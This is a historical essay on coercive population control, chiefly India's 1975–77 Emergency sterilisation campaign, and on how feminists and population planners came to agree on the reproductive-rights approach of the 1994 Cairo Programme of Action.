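On 25 June 1975 Prime Minister Indira Gandhi declared a state of emergency, less than two weeks after a court annulled her election to parliament. For 21 months her government ruled by decree, jailed its opponents and censored the press. Her younger son Sanjay held no government office, but officials feared him. In February 1976 he made family planning the first point of his political programme. In April the government announced a population policy that allowed any state to pass a law making sterilisation compulsory. The policy ruled out a national law for the time being, but only because India lacked the doctors and clinics to carry it out.

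No compulsory sterilization law came into force in India. Maharashtra's legislature passed one in August 1976, but the president did not sign it, and other states waited to see what he would do. Officials instead coerced people through their ordinary powers over jobs, permits and benefits. This made the coercion harder to challenge because courts had no statute to strike down. The Emergency had also left citizens with little access to the courts.

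The health ministry raised the national sterilisation target from 2.5 million in 1975–76 to nearly 4.3 million in 1976–77, and many state governments then raised their own shares. *Theorizing the Relation between State Capacity and Symbolic Power* (2023) attributes the states' increases to their leaders' wish to please Sanjay Gandhi. Uttar Pradesh raised its target from 400,000 to 1.5 million, although it had missed a target of 175,000 the year before. Andhra Pradesh raised its target from 400,000 to 600,000 and divided it among 22 districts. Each doctor in charge of a health centre had to deliver 375 cases in ten months, each health visitor 100 and each nurse-midwife 50. Schoolteachers and lecturers had to find twenty people each.

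The penalties reached every level of the civil service. Uttar Pradesh required every government employee to recruit people for sterilisation or risk losing salary or pay rises. Bihar stopped the pay of primary school teachers who missed their quotas. Assam ordered the dismissal of underperforming health educators, and Rajasthan recorded the results in senior district officers' confidential reports, which decided promotions. Haryana also told its employees with three or more children to be sterilised themselves by the end of October 1976 or face disciplinary action.

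The campaign also put pressure on people when they needed something from the state. According to the Association for Asian Studies, officials required a sterilisation certificate before paying salaries or renewing driving, rickshaw and sales tax licences, and hospitals refused free treatment without one. Bet On It's *India, 1977* quotes a longer list from Connelly's *Fatal Misconception* that includes land, irrigation water, electricity and ration cards. Rich people could do without most of these. Ticket inspectors offered vasectomies to passengers who could not pay the fine for travelling without a ticket, and building contractors threatened to withhold labourers' wages. Police in Karnataka used a law against begging to send beggars to hospital for sterilisation.

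In some places officials used force directly. The men of Uttawar, a village in Haryana, asked to delay sterilisation until after the harvest. On 6 November 1976 police surrounded the village, arrested the men on invented charges of anti-national activity and took them to a clinic, where staff sterilised them despite doctors' objections that some were not eligible. The Association for Asian Studies reports that police in Uttar Pradesh shot dead 13 people in one village that resisted and 25 in the town of Muzaffarnagar.

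*Data on Sterilization* (2025), the Indian Ministry of Home Affairs' answer to a question in parliament, gives official totals of 2,624,755 sterilisations in 1975–76 and 8,132,209 in 1976–77. The figures come from the Shah Commission, an inquiry that the next government set up in 1977 under a retired chief justice. The commission also received reports of 1,774 deaths linked to the operations and 548 complaints that officials had sterilised unmarried people.

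Nobody knows how many of these people agreed freely. The first year's total includes nearly three months before the Emergency, and some men wanted the operation or the money. The official count rose from less than a million in seven months of 1975 to nearly 5 million in the same months of 1976. Gulhati doubted that all the reported operations had taken place, but argued that if they had, only widespread pressure could explain the increase, because better publicity could not have worked so quickly. The Luminary, a postgraduate magazine at Lancaster University, reports that doctors sterilised 1.7 million people in September 1976 alone, as many as in an average year of the previous decade. The states exceeded the health ministry's target for 1976–77 by nearly 3.9 million, or 48 per cent of the year's operations. This excess is only a rough measure of the pressure, since some people within the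 target had no choice and some beyond it may have been willing.

Targets alone cannot explain the coercion during the Emergency, because India had used them for a decade with much less violence. Indian History Collective's *The Emergency Package*, which draws on the historian Gyan Prakash, rightly traces the Emergency to habits of government older than Indira Gandhi's rule. Williams (2014), in *Storming the Citadels of Poverty*, similarly finds that officials treated family planning as a technical remedy for poverty. The Emergency removed the usual restraints. In 1970, a teacher who missed a quota could complain about the penalty, and a newspaper could print what the police had done in a village, but neither was safe by 1976.

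### What foreign funders knew and paid for

Foreign governments had encouraged India's programme for years. The Association for Asian Studies reports that in 1965, when India faced famine, President Johnson refused food aid until the Indian government agreed to offer incentives for sterilisation. The World Bank lent India $66 million for its sterilisation programme between 1972 and 1980. Gulhati cites the Bank's own 1974 study, which found that payments at the vasectomy camps helped to attract people with very low incomes.

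McNamara visited India during the campaign, landing in Calcutta on 6 November 1976, the day of the raid on Uttawar. Five days later he had an appointment with Karan Singh, the health minister. His briefing papers included a note on family planning with the new population policy, which allowed compulsory sterilisation, attached. Organiser's *Ford, Rockefeller Foundation cajoled PM Indira Gandhi to commit human rights abuses* (2024) quotes him as saying, "At long last, India is moving to effectively address its population problem." Organiser, a Hindu nationalist weekly long hostile to the Gandhis' party, gives no source for the remark.

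Astral Codex Ten goes further and says the Bank made its help conditional on more sterilisations. The Bank's own papers cast some doubt on how much such a condition could have achieved. India had needed American wheat in 1965, but by October 1976 it had record grain stocks, and the Bank expected its foreign reserves to reach $3.5 billion within months. India was still the Bank's largest borrower, with $5.8 billion committed over the years, so McNamara could have objected and been heard. There is therefore much stronger evidence that foreigners tolerated and helped to pay for the campaign than that they forced India into it.

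### The election of 1977

Indira Gandhi called an election in January 1977 and lost it in March. Her Congress party's share of the vote fell from 43.9 per cent in 1971 to 34.5 per cent. In *The Issue that Inflamed India*, Malkin reported for *Time* that the sterilisation campaign was the main reason she lost. The table shows the home ministry's figures for 1976–77 alongside Congress's results in seven parts of the country.

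| State or territory | Central target | Operations | Operations as share of target | Congress seats compared with 1971 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delhi | 29,000 | 138,517 | 478% | Lost all |
| Haryana | 52,000 | 222,000 | 427% | Lost all |
| Madhya Pradesh | 267,500 | 1,001,000 | 374% | Lost nearly all |
| Uttar Pradesh | 400,000 | 837,000 | 209% | Lost all |
| Andhra Pradesh | 400,000 | 741,713 | 185% | Gained |
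| Tamil Nadu | 500,000 | 569,756 | 114% | Gained |
| Kerala | 222,500 | 206,600 | 93% | Gained |

The pattern supports Malkin's explanation. *When Sterilizations Lower Immunizations* (Pelras and Renk, 2022) also found that voters in the most coercive states were more likely to reject the party in power. But Andhra Pradesh does not fit this explanation well, because its officials nearly doubled the central target and Congress still gained seats. Sanjay's influence was also strongest in the north, where voters had other reasons to resent his rule.

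Pelras and Renk's main finding is that excessive sterilisation during the Emergency reduced childhood vaccination. They compared children born to the same mothers before and after the Emergency, in states with more and less coercion. They counted sterilisations as excessive if they exceeded the level the central government considered achievable. Where half of the operations were excessive, children born afterwards were 34 per cent less likely to receive the vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus than they would have been without the excess. That amounts to about six million fewer vaccinated children. The most likely explanation is that parents no longer trusted government health workers.

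The new government rejected compulsion and renamed the programme from family planning to family welfare. The number of sterilisations fell by about 90% in a year. But the government kept the programme's staff and offices, and central targets lasted until 1996. Men had learned to avoid the clinics, so health workers afterwards filled their quotas mainly with women.

### China and Indonesia

China set targets for births themselves. During the 1970s the government pressed couples to marry later and have fewer children, and fertility fell from nearly six births per woman to under three before the one-child policy was introduced in 1979 and 1980. Under the policy, couples needed official permission to have a child. Those who had one without it could be fined heavily or lose their jobs, and local officials forced many women to have abortions. In 1983 the government ordered sterilisation for couples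 with two or more children, and doctors performed over 20 million operations that year, mostly on women. The next year it began to let more rural couples have a second child. In 1991 it tightened enforcement again by making local leaders personally responsible for meeting birth targets. Targets led to coercion in much the same way as in India, but the Chinese government did not have to face an election.

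MercatorNet's *The shameful history of population control*, an opinion piece that relies on Connelly, accuses the IPPF and UNFPA of supporting China's programme while knowing it was coercive. The charge is plausible because in 1983 the United Nations gave its first Population Award jointly to Indira Gandhi and Qian Xinzhong, the minister in charge of China's campaign.

Indonesia relied less on sterilisation and more on pills, injections, IUDs and implants. According to Think Global Health's *Learning from History's Mistakes on Contraception*, the government reportedly used targets to motivate health workers and counted the programme's results in local officials' performance reviews. Officials, sometimes with soldiers, gathered women for mass drives known as safaris. These contraceptives were reversible, but critics reported that some clinics would not remove an implant before its five years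 were up. This pressure is easy to miss in national statistics, which count a woman who was refused removal as a satisfied long-term user.

### Sterilisation abuse in the United States

Americans had practised coercion at home long before their government paid for family planning abroad. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927) the Supreme Court ruled eight to one that Virginia could sterilise Carrie Buck as mentally deficient, although she had made the honour roll at school. Astral Codex Ten puts the number of people sterilised under such policies at 60,000 to 150,000. *Down But Not Out*, an article on vasectomy programmes, dates the official end of the practice to 1981 and notes reports of later cases.

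Federal money for family planning created new opportunities for abuse. In 1973 a federally funded clinic in Montgomery, Alabama, sterilised two Black sisters, Minnie Lee and Mary Alice Relf, aged fourteen and twelve. Their mother, who could not read, had signed the form with an X, believing she was agreeing to contraceptive injections. In the case that followed, *Relf v. Weinberger* (1974), a federal judge found that officials had coerced an unknown number of poor people into sterilisation by threatening to withdraw their welfare benefits. In 1976 government auditors counted 3,406 sterilisations of Native American women over about three years in four of the Indian Health Service's twelve areas, and found that many consent forms did not meet federal rules.

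These clinics had no birth-rate goal or quotas, so coercion does not require targets. But Indian officials used the same threat as in *Relf*, since in both countries the person asking for consent also controlled something the patient needed. Quotas made such threats more common by giving every official a reason to use that power.

### How typical was coercion?

Defenders of family planning object to treating India and China as representative of the whole movement. O'Sullivan, in a 2022 essay for The Overpopulation Project, argues that most programmes from the 1960s to the 1980s used only voluntary measures and that family planning professionals opposed coercion long before Cairo. She rightly objects to a 2014 UNFPA review that, by her account, described all earlier population control as ignoring people's wishes and health. Thailand, one of her examples, lowered its birth rate quickly through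 publicity and easy access to contraceptives.

Her claim is more convincing if we count countries rather than people. In the late 1970s India and China had about half the population of the developing world. Her list of successes also includes Vietnam, which from 1988 penalised couples who had more than two children. And the UN's award to Gandhi and Qian suggests that the profession was not united against coercion. The better defence is that slowing population growth did not require force, and an experiment in Bangladesh tested that idea well.

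Matlab is a poor rural district where a research centre had been recording births and deaths since the 1960s. A scheme there that only handed out pills and condoms had had little lasting effect. In 1977 the centre began a new service in about half of the villages and left the rest with the ordinary government programme. Local married women visited each household every two weeks, offered a choice of contraceptives, and helped women manage side effects or switch methods. In the villages with the new service, the share of married women using contraception rose from about 7 per cent to a third within eighteen months, and many chose injections, which they could stop. By 1982 fertility there was about 15 per cent lower than in the comparison villages, and a gap remained into the 1990s.

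The Matlab result is strong evidence that many women wanted fewer children and would use contraception if someone brought it to them and helped when it caused problems. It also allows a fair comparison with a less careful programme, because Bangladesh's government paid people for sterilisation in the same years. Betsy Hartmann and other critics reported that officials had withheld relief food from women who refused to be sterilised. Matlab is weaker evidence of what a whole country could have done, because the research centre trained, supplied and supervised its workers better than most health ministries could afford to.

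## How feminists and population planners became allies

The alliance behind the Cairo agreement took twenty years to form. In 1974 the leading population experts were nearly all men, and they paid little attention to their feminist critics. By 1994 most of them had accepted a policy that feminists had largely designed. Between those years, the experts lost funding, arguments and political allies, while the feminists learned how United Nations conferences worked.

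### Bucharest, 1974

A year before the World Population Conference in Bucharest, two dozen experts met at a villa on Lake Como to discuss foreign aid for family planning. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, no women attended, and only two of the participants came from the global South. The experts expected governments at the Bucharest conference to endorse lower birth rates.

The draft plan met opposition on the first day at Bucharest. China's chief delegate accused the superpowers of plundering poor countries and dismissed fears about population. Even India and Egypt, which wanted lower birth rates at home, complained that the West used most of the world's resources while calling other countries overpopulated. *Bombast in Bucharest* (Carder and Park, 1975) reports that delegates submitted over 200 amendments in the first two days. The final plan only invited governments to consider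 setting their own targets. Carder worked for the UN's population fund, but both men were radical opponents of population control and celebrated the result as a victory over imperialism.

The governments that resisted foreign birth targets were mostly defending their own freedom, and only sometimes women's. A government could reject those targets and still impose its own. Sheldon Segal of the Population Council, for example, credited the slogan "development is the best contraceptive" to Karan Singh, who was India's health minister during the Emergency.

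A UN conference had proclaimed in 1968 that parents have a right to decide on family size. Delegates also extended this right to all couples and individuals. Few neo-Malthusians objected, because they could use the language of rights to answer the charge of neo-colonialism. But Hodgson and Watkins argue that this language weakened their position in the long run. A government that offers contraception to slow population growth has a reason to press women who refuse it, but if women have a right to decide, pressing them is wrong whatever their decisions do to the birth rate. Feminists later built their case on the clause granting this right.

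John D. Rockefeller 3rd provided the biggest surprise at Bucharest. At the Population Tribune, a parallel forum for non-governmental organisations, he called for a "deep and probing reappraisal" of the field and for new attention to the role of women. Bernard Berelson, the Population Council's president, had drafted him a speech about reducing birth rates, but Joan Dunlop, an adviser Rockefeller had hired the year before, thought Berelson's approach "sexless". She and Adrienne Germain, another women's health advocate, wrote the speech that Rockefeller gave. Dunlop had already told him that a very small number of men controlled all the money and ideas in the field.

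Segal felt that Rockefeller had "sold them out". Dunlop recalls in PRB's *John D. Rockefeller 3rd, Statesman and Founder of the Population Council* (2000) that many people who had worked on contraceptives took the speech as a personal and professional rejection. Carder and Park, by contrast, thought it was a rhetorical concession. They had some reason to be suspicious, because a month later Rockefeller assured the Council's leaders of his support so carefully that Dunlop worried he would seem to be backing down.

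Rockefeller's later decisions suggest that he meant it. In 1976 he and Dunlop chose George Zeidenstein to lead the Council, against the advice of Berelson and of Ford's population director. Zeidenstein called himself a feminist and had supported local women leaders as Ford's representative in Bangladesh. Rockefeller also became the main donor to an American Civil Liberties Union project defending legal abortion, according to Open Society Foundations' *Remembering Joan Dunlop*. His new position affected appointments and grants in New York, but it did not prevent India's sterilisation campaign, which began the year after he changed his mind.

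### The women's health movement

Feminists had attacked population control before Bucharest, with little effect. In the early 1970s the American historian Linda Gordon traced it to eugenics, and another left-wing writer, Bonnie Mass, described it as a way to preserve Western power. Neither objected to a society planning its births, and Mass even held up China and Cuba as models. Hodgson and Watkins suspect that population experts could ignore these critics because they were outsiders with little scientific standing and used anticapitalist language.

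Women's health groups had a more practical complaint. Many of them wanted contraception but opposed methods that harmed women, especially those that researchers had developed without enough concern for safety (Nair, Kirbat and Sexton, *A Decade After Cairo*, 2004). Population planners liked IUDs, injections and implants because they work for months or years without effort from the user. Feminists distrusted these methods because a woman can stop taking a pill on her own but needs a clinic's help to have an implant removed.

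Feminist groups won some important fights in the United States. In 1977 the National Women's Health Network obtained stronger warnings on packets of birth control pills, despite opposition from drug companies and neo-Malthusians. Feminists also helped block American approval of the injectable contraceptive Depo-Provera in 1978 and 1984, against the wishes of its manufacturer, USAID and the IPPF.

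In July 1984, women's health activists from many countries met in Amsterdam under the slogan "No to Population Control... Women Decide!" The campaign that organised the meeting became the Women's Global Network for Reproductive Rights. Left-wing American feminists had introduced the phrase "reproductive rights" because they found "abortion rights" too narrow. They wanted poor women to have the means to raise children as well as to avoid having them.

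The International Women's Health Coalition, by contrast, began in 1980 with a grant from the Population Crisis Committee, a group that lobbied for population control. At first it supported providers of early abortion in developing countries. Dunlop became its president in 1984 and Germain its vice-president. They widened its work to other parts of women's health and replaced the Committee's money with grants from the Ford, MacArthur, Hewlett and Mellon foundations. Both women had worked in the population establishment, Germain as head of Ford's population programme in Bangladesh. In 1987 Dunlop saw a historic opportunity, because AIDS had renewed interest in condoms and conservative attacks on family planning were pushing liberals in the population field to look for feminist allies.

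Development Alternatives with Women for a New Era (DAWN) is a network of feminists from the global South. At a meeting in Rio de Janeiro in 1990, it chose reproductive rights as one of three themes to prepare for coming UN conferences, alongside the environment and alternative economics. Its book for Cairo, *Population and Reproductive Rights*, related women's lives in households and communities to macroeconomic policy. Two DAWN members, Sonia Correa and Gita Sen, later wrote a history of the campaign with Germain, describing how the three helped to build an international feminist consensus, starting in the 1970s (Correa, Germain and Sen 2016). They are judging their own work, but their partnership helps correct the picture given by Hodgson and Watkins, who deliberately studied only Americans.

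In 1990 Judith Bruce of the Population Council gave the movement a practical standard. Her framework judged a family planning service by six elements:

- the choice of methods on offer
- the information that clients receive, including about side effects
- the technical skill of the staff
- how staff treat clients
- follow-up, so that women can continue or switch methods
- whether the service fits with the other health care that clients need

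A clinic that offers only sterilisation does badly on the first element, however many people it sterilises, and a nurse who hides side effects to fill her quota fails on the second. Planners who cared only about birth rates also had a reason to adopt the framework, because women are more likely to keep using a method if it suits them and they get help with any problems. The home visitors in Matlab had already worked much like this. Feminists and planners could agree on how to run a clinic even though they disagreed about its purpose.

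### From common enemy to common position

Ronald Reagan's election as president in 1980 did not bring feminists and neo-Malthusians together, even though his administration threatened both groups by opposing abortion and denying that population growth was a serious problem. Each group cared little about what the other stood to lose. Neo-Malthusians considered abortion an expensive and inefficient way to lower birth rates. USAID kept its family planning budget by cutting every connection with abortion and presenting contraception as part of maternal and child health. Some feminists welcomed the new emphasis on maternal and child health because it put health ahead of population.

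American conservatives were also early opponents of coercion. Senderowicz and Nandagiri point out that conservative politicians linked their opposition to abortion with opposition to forced sterilisation, and that American aid policy gradually extended the principle of voluntary choice to reversible contraceptives. They conclude that resistance to coercive family planning came from conservative politics before it had an explicit feminist rationale. That may be right about aid policy, but it is too strong as a general history, because left-wing feminists and Black organisations were attacking population control by the early 1970s.

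Meanwhile, the neo-Malthusians grew weaker. The Ford and Rockefeller foundations had cut their population grants in the decade after Bucharest. A 1986 National Academy of Sciences report undermined the claim that population growth seriously held back development. The end of the Cold War removed the fear of communism that had won the movement support in Washington.

Environmentalists were the obvious replacement ally for the neo-Malthusians, but environmental groups did not want to offend feminists, or Southern partners who blamed the rich world's consumption. At the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, women campaigners spent two days attacking population control in a tent outside the official meeting, and the governments' final declaration mentioned population only indirectly. By the last preparatory meeting for Cairo, environmental groups were coordinating their proposals with the women's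 caucus, and feminists had become the ally the neo-Malthusians most needed.

The feminists first had to agree among themselves. In March 1993 the International Women's Health Coalition began circulating a statement that opposed all coercion, including incentives, and proposed that women run women's health services. More than 2,200 people signed it. In January 1994 the Coalition used Ford money to bring over 200 activists to Rio for five days, many of them hostile to any talk of a population problem. The activists recorded in a joint statement that a significant number of them considered population policies inherently coercive. They still agreed to go to Cairo with a united voice and to work within the conference's rules.

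Several writers, including Germain, Nowrojee and Pyne in *Setting a New Agenda* (1994), set out what a feminist policy might contain. According to Hodgson and Watkins, the position that emerged was that a stable world population was desirable but did not justify compulsion, that governments should provide contraception because individuals had a right to it, and that birth rates would stay low only if women gained more power over their lives.

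The American government adopted much of this position after Bill Clinton became president in 1993. Timothy Wirth, the official in charge of preparing for the Cairo conference, was an environmentalist who initially worried about population numbers. Feminists spent about a year teaching him their view, and by March 1994 he was calling women's empowerment and rights top priorities.

### The calculation that joined rights to lower fertility

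Steven Sinding tried to show neo-Malthusians that they would lose nothing by giving up targets, which would make it much easier for them to do so. He had led USAID's population programme in the 1980s and then moved to the Rockefeller Foundation. In *Reflections on the changing nature of the population movement*, Sinding (2016) recalls that the strength of the women's movement alarmed him. He thought its members were overreacting to abuses in a few countries, and he feared that governments would lose interest in family planning. In 1992, at an IPPF conference in New Delhi, he presented a calculation that he hoped could be common ground. He published it the next year and took up the argument again in 1994 with John Ross and Allan Rosenfield.

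Sinding (1993), in *Getting to Replacement*, started with 12 countries that had both a numerical target and a recent survey of women's wishes. Some governments had set targets for births rather than contraceptive use, so he converted them with a formula:

births per woman = 7.03 − 0.0662 × percentage using contraception

Ghana's target was four births per woman, which by this formula required 45.8 per cent of couples to use contraception. He then calculated how far use would have to rise to reach each target, and compared that increase with unmet need. If unmet need was larger than the increase, the country would pass its target just by serving women who already said they wanted to delay or avoid pregnancy. The table shows the calculation for six of the countries. The first four columns of figures are percentages, and the last is the difference in percentage points.

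| Country and target year | Using contraception | Target | Increase required | Unmet need | Use if need were met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tunisia, 1991 | 49.8 | 51.0 | 1.2 | 15.7 | 14.5 above target |
| Pakistan, 1988 | 11.9 | 16.6 | 4.7 | 28.0 | 23.3 above |
| Egypt, 2000 | 47.6 | 60.0 | 12.4 | 25.2 | 12.8 above |
| India, 2000 | 40.1 | 60.0 | 19.9 | 18.3 | 1.6 below |
| Ghana, 2000 | 12.9 | 45.8 | 32.9 | 26.6 | 6.3 below |
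| Nigeria, 2000 | 6.0 | 45.8 | 39.8 | 20.8 | 19.0 below |

Meeting unmet need would have taken nine of the 12 countries past their targets. Later accounts state this result a little more strongly. Hodgson and Watkins report it as true of every country, while the Guttmacher Institute, which studies reproductive health policy, more cautiously reports it as true of almost every country that had set a target.

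Even nine out of 12 makes the argument look stronger than it is, because many of the targets were old and easy. Six of the nine successful countries had target years of 1991 or earlier, and Botswana's contraceptive use was already more than double its 1985 target. Among the six countries whose deadlines had not yet passed, unmet need was large enough in only three. India would probably have been a fourth, since its figure left out women who wanted to delay their next birth.

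Sinding also made a rough estimate for the developing world. About 17 per cent of married women of reproductive age had an unmet need, which he lowered to 12 per cent by assuming that China had none. Earlier research suggested that a 15-point rise in contraceptive use lowers fertility by about one birth per woman. A 12-point rise would therefore lower it by 0.8, from 3.9 births to about 3.1. That is a little under half the drop needed to reach 2.1, roughly the level at which a population eventually stops growing.

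These figures rest on the assumption that every woman with an unmet need would start using contraception if a good service reached her. Some would not, for instance because they feared side effects or their husbands objected. Sinding called his analysis very rough and preliminary, and added that poor countries would still need to reduce poverty and improve women's lives before couples wanted only two children. His more modest conclusion, that in many countries a programme could drop its targets and still expect fertility to fall, was sound.

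The calculation settled what clinics should do only while women wanted fewer children than they were having. The two sides would disagree in Nigeria, for example, if every woman got what she wanted and the country still missed its target. A neo-Malthusian would then have a reason to persuade women to want smaller families, but a defender of reproductive rights would not. Senderowicz (2022), in *Supply-Side Versus Demand-Side Unmet Need*, argues that the idea of unmet need is largely what has held this fragile balance together.

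Feminists also argued that birth rates would not stay low unless women gained equality. The evidence for this more ambitious claim was much weaker. Educated women do tend to have fewer children, but demographers knew of many places where fertility had fallen without equality, including China in the 1970s.

### What each side gained and gave up

Hodgson and Watkins describe the Cairo agreement as a contract between two movements that shared few beliefs. Feminists wanted health services that most family planning clinics did not provide, such as treatment for sexually transmitted infections, safe abortion, and care for unmarried women. They could have raised money and built clinics themselves, as the population movement had done over several decades, but it was much quicker to use what that movement already had. In return they gave lukewarm support to the goal of a stable population, although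 Germain admitted in 1994 that most of her constituency probably did not think population was a problem. They also risked a break with radical feminists, who believed that blaming poverty on population growth meant blaming poor women.

Neo-Malthusians gained a justification for family planning that did not depend on economists' changing estimates and that few politicians wanted to attack. They also won over many of their loudest critics. In exchange, they gave up targets and incentives and agreed to add health services that would make their programmes several times more expensive. If donors did not provide the extra money, contraception would have to compete with those services for funding.

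The agreement favoured the feminists on paper, and Hodgson and Watkins call it one-sided. But the population planners still controlled most of the budgets and clinics, so the feminists depended on them to carry it out. Hodgson and Watkins were too pessimistic in expecting the alliance to break at the first change of circumstances, since Senderowicz and Nandagiri still found its influence in family planning programmes thirty years later.

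The Vatican helped to keep feminists and population planners allied at Cairo, where its delegation fought to remove any endorsement of abortion from the draft text. Senderowicz and Nandagiri quote the demographer Rachel Robinson, who argues that support for abortion in both groups gave them a shared enemy. Reagan had been a shared enemy too, but in the 1980s the two groups had no joint programme to defend. By 1994 both had accepted the draft, so an attack on it threatened both. The dispute also drew attention away from a bigger change, as reporters covered every clash over abortion but hardly noticed how little the draft now said about reducing population growth.

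### The feminists who refused

Betsy Hartmann, the alliance's best-known critic, describes herself in *Population control in the new world order* as a strong believer in voluntary birth control and abortion. She argued in 1990 that population agencies were adopting the language of women's rights because it let them avoid harder questions of race and class. She noted that they would call for girls' education but not for land reform or the cancellation of poor countries' debts. This gives her argument some support, because educating girls was expected to lower fertility and so suited agencies whether their motive was women's rights or population control. But it doesn't prove bad faith, since an agency that specialises in contraception may have ordinary reasons to leave land reform to others.

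Farida Akhter, a Bangladeshi activist, went further and called reproductive rights "nothing but the slogan for population control in disguise". The American political scientist Rosalind Petchesky saw an "almost feminist vision" in the agreement, but thought the conventional economic model that came with it would make that vision impossible to achieve. For example, a woman who cannot pay the hospital's fee gets little benefit from a right to safe childbirth. Petchesky also criticised the agreement for omitting racism and colonialism, which had shaped the programmes it was meant to reform.

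The Women's Global Network for Reproductive Rights had similar doubts. Before the Cairo conference, Loes Keysers of the Network argued that reproductive health also depended on food, income and clean water, and required "a completely overhauled system" (quoted in Sexton, Nair and Kirbat's article on the years after Cairo). The Network's staff still went to Cairo and joined the forum for non-governmental organisations, which about 4,000 people attended, to speak out on population policy (Duetting 1994, *The Cairo conference and reproductive rights*).

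Some women in the alliance were uneasy too. Elizabeth McGrory, who had worked on population at the Ford and MacArthur foundations, worried that the lack of opposition meant the establishment was borrowing feminist language but would do nothing. At the last preparatory meeting, Bella Abzug, a former US congresswoman who led a women's environmental organisation, asked whether governments would pay to educate a girl for any reason except to persuade her to have fewer children.

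Defenders of the alliance could reply that women who stayed outside it would have won nothing. In Cumberland's interview *From population control to human rights*, Germain lists what activists asked governments for at Cairo, including contraception, safe abortion, maternity care and treatment for sexually transmitted infections. Only health ministries and large donors could provide these nationwide, and both had ignored the feminist critics of the early 1970s.

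Feminists outside the population establishment had won warnings on the pill, delayed Depo-Provera and helped to keep population control out of the Rio declaration. They were much better at stopping things than at getting clinics built or staffed. Their hostility probably also helped the women who negotiated, because population officials who remembered the tent at Rio had good reason to reach an agreement with Dunlop and Germain before Cairo.

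## What the Cairo agreement changed and what it kept

In April 1994 government delegates met in New York and drafted the Programme of Action, putting square brackets around the phrases they still disputed. They spent much of the September conference in Cairo arguing over those phrases, in a main committee chaired by Fred Sai of Ghana, and adopted the final text on 13 September. The United Nations' *Programme of Action of the International Conference on Population and Development* (1994) has sixteen chapters and covers subjects from breastfeeding to refugees. Only a few paragraphs bear on whether governments had given up population control, and in several of these the delegates reused wording from earlier conferences.

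The table compares those paragraphs with the plan from the Bucharest conference (United Nations, 1975) and the Mexico City recommendations in the *Report of the International Conference on Population, 1984* (United Nations, 1984).

| Subject | Bucharest, 1974 | Mexico City, 1984 | Cairo, 1994 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right to decide on children | Belongs to all couples and individuals, who also have responsibilities to the community | Same right, same responsibilities | Same again, plus a right to the highest standard of sexual and reproductive health |
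| Women's control of fertility | Planning births improves women's status | An important basis for other rights | A cornerstone of population programmes |
| Targets | Countries may consider national goals for birth rates | Governments with fertility policies should set national targets, and family planning programmes should set operational ones | National goals are legitimate, but recruitment quotas for providers are not |
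| Incentives and disincentives | Must not violate human rights | Must be neither coercive nor discriminatory | Mostly ineffective; governments should rely mainly on education and voluntary measures |
| Abortion | Fewer illegal abortions | Never a method to promote as family planning | Same rule, but abortion should be safe where it is not against the law |
| Population growth | Countries that think it harmful may adopt policies; no world norm for family size | Same invitation to act | Early stabilisation would make a crucial contribution to sustainable development |

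The clearest reversal is on targets. Most of the other changes expanded or strengthened something that governments had already accepted.

### Women's health and the right to decide

Principle 4 calls "women's ability to control their own fertility" a cornerstone of population programmes, together with equality between the sexes and an end to violence against women. Governments had taken a similar position at Mexico City, where they also described a better status for women as a goal in itself that would influence family size. There they had put women's control of fertility in the introduction to one group of recommendations, and at Cairo they moved it into the principles for the whole agreement.

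Paragraph 7.2 defines reproductive health, and 7.6 lists the corresponding services that every country should try to offer through primary care by 2015, including contraception, care during pregnancy and birth, and treatment for infertility and sexually transmitted diseases. Some of this was old too, since the Bucharest plan had asked family planning services to help couples who could not have children. The new element was a single standard with a deadline, which meant that a health ministry offering only contraception could no longer claim to be doing what governments had agreed.

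Paragraph 7.3 covers reproductive rights. Delegates were careful to say that these "embrace certain human rights that are already recognized", and they stated in the preamble that the conference created no new ones. They took the right to decide on the number and spacing of children almost word for word from Bucharest. They added the right to make these decisions free of discrimination, coercion and violence, although the Mexico City declaration had already included the words "without coercion".

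They also kept a qualification from 1974, that people should consider their responsibilities towards the community when they decide. The Center for Reproductive Law & Policy, an American legal advocacy group, objected to this in *The Cairo Conference*, a briefing published six weeks after the conference. The briefing counts at least four references to responsible decisions in paragraph 7.3 and calls them a covert attempt to limit reproductive choice. The worry is reasonable, because an official could quote the passage to dissuade a mother of four from having a fifth child. But the same paragraph rules out coercion, so he could not use it to justify punishing her.

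The most heated argument over paragraph 7.3 was about the word "individuals" in the phrase "couples and individuals". According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 5–13 September 1994* (1994), more than 70 delegates spoke about the paragraph on one Saturday, and many from Central American and Muslim countries wanted to remove the word. Zimbabwe's delegate answered that individuals needed the right in order to remain celibate or refuse sex, and doubted that the Vatican would want to take that away. Sai pointed out that governments had accepted the phrase since Bucharest, and it stayed. Without the word "individuals", an unmarried woman would have had no claim under the paragraph, and a wife might have needed her husband's agreement.

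### What paragraph 7.12 forbids and permits

Under paragraph 7.12, demographic goals are "legitimately the subject of government development strategies", but governments should not impose them on family planning providers as "targets or quotas for the recruitment of clients". In India, officials had turned a national birth-rate goal into a quota of operations for each nurse. Under the agreement, governments should not do this, but they may still announce that they want 25 births per thousand people by a certain year, budget for it, and advertise small families on the radio.

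Under paragraph 7.12, governments should define their family planning goals by unmet need instead of quotas. Suppose 2,000 women in a district say in a survey that they want to avoid pregnancy but use no contraception. The ministry can plan staff and supplies for 2,000 women. If only 1,200 come to the clinic, a nurse under the old system would be 800 short of her quota and might lose her pay. Under 7.12, she has done nothing wrong, and the ministry should find out why the others stayed away.

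This was a real change from the Mexico City recommendations, in which governments told family planning programmes to set targets "at the operational level". They did so seven years after India's Emergency ended and one year after China's mass sterilisation campaign. They added that programmes should respect people's right to decide, but did not explain how a nurse with a quota could do so.

Paragraph 7.12 still leaves gaps. The Center for Reproductive Law & Policy called the paragraph's position on targets unclear and asked whether a country pursuing a broad fertility target was complying. The wording suggests that it was, as long as the target was not imposed on family planning providers. The Center also noted that the ban mentions only the recruitment of clients, so it might not cover quotas for keeping women on a method. This was a practical concern in Indonesia, where critics had reported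 clinics refusing to remove implants. The ban also does not apply to penalties on parents, such as China's fines for unauthorised births, because a fine is not an order to a provider. In both cases, an objector would have to rely on the paragraph's general rule that coercion "has no part to play" in family planning.

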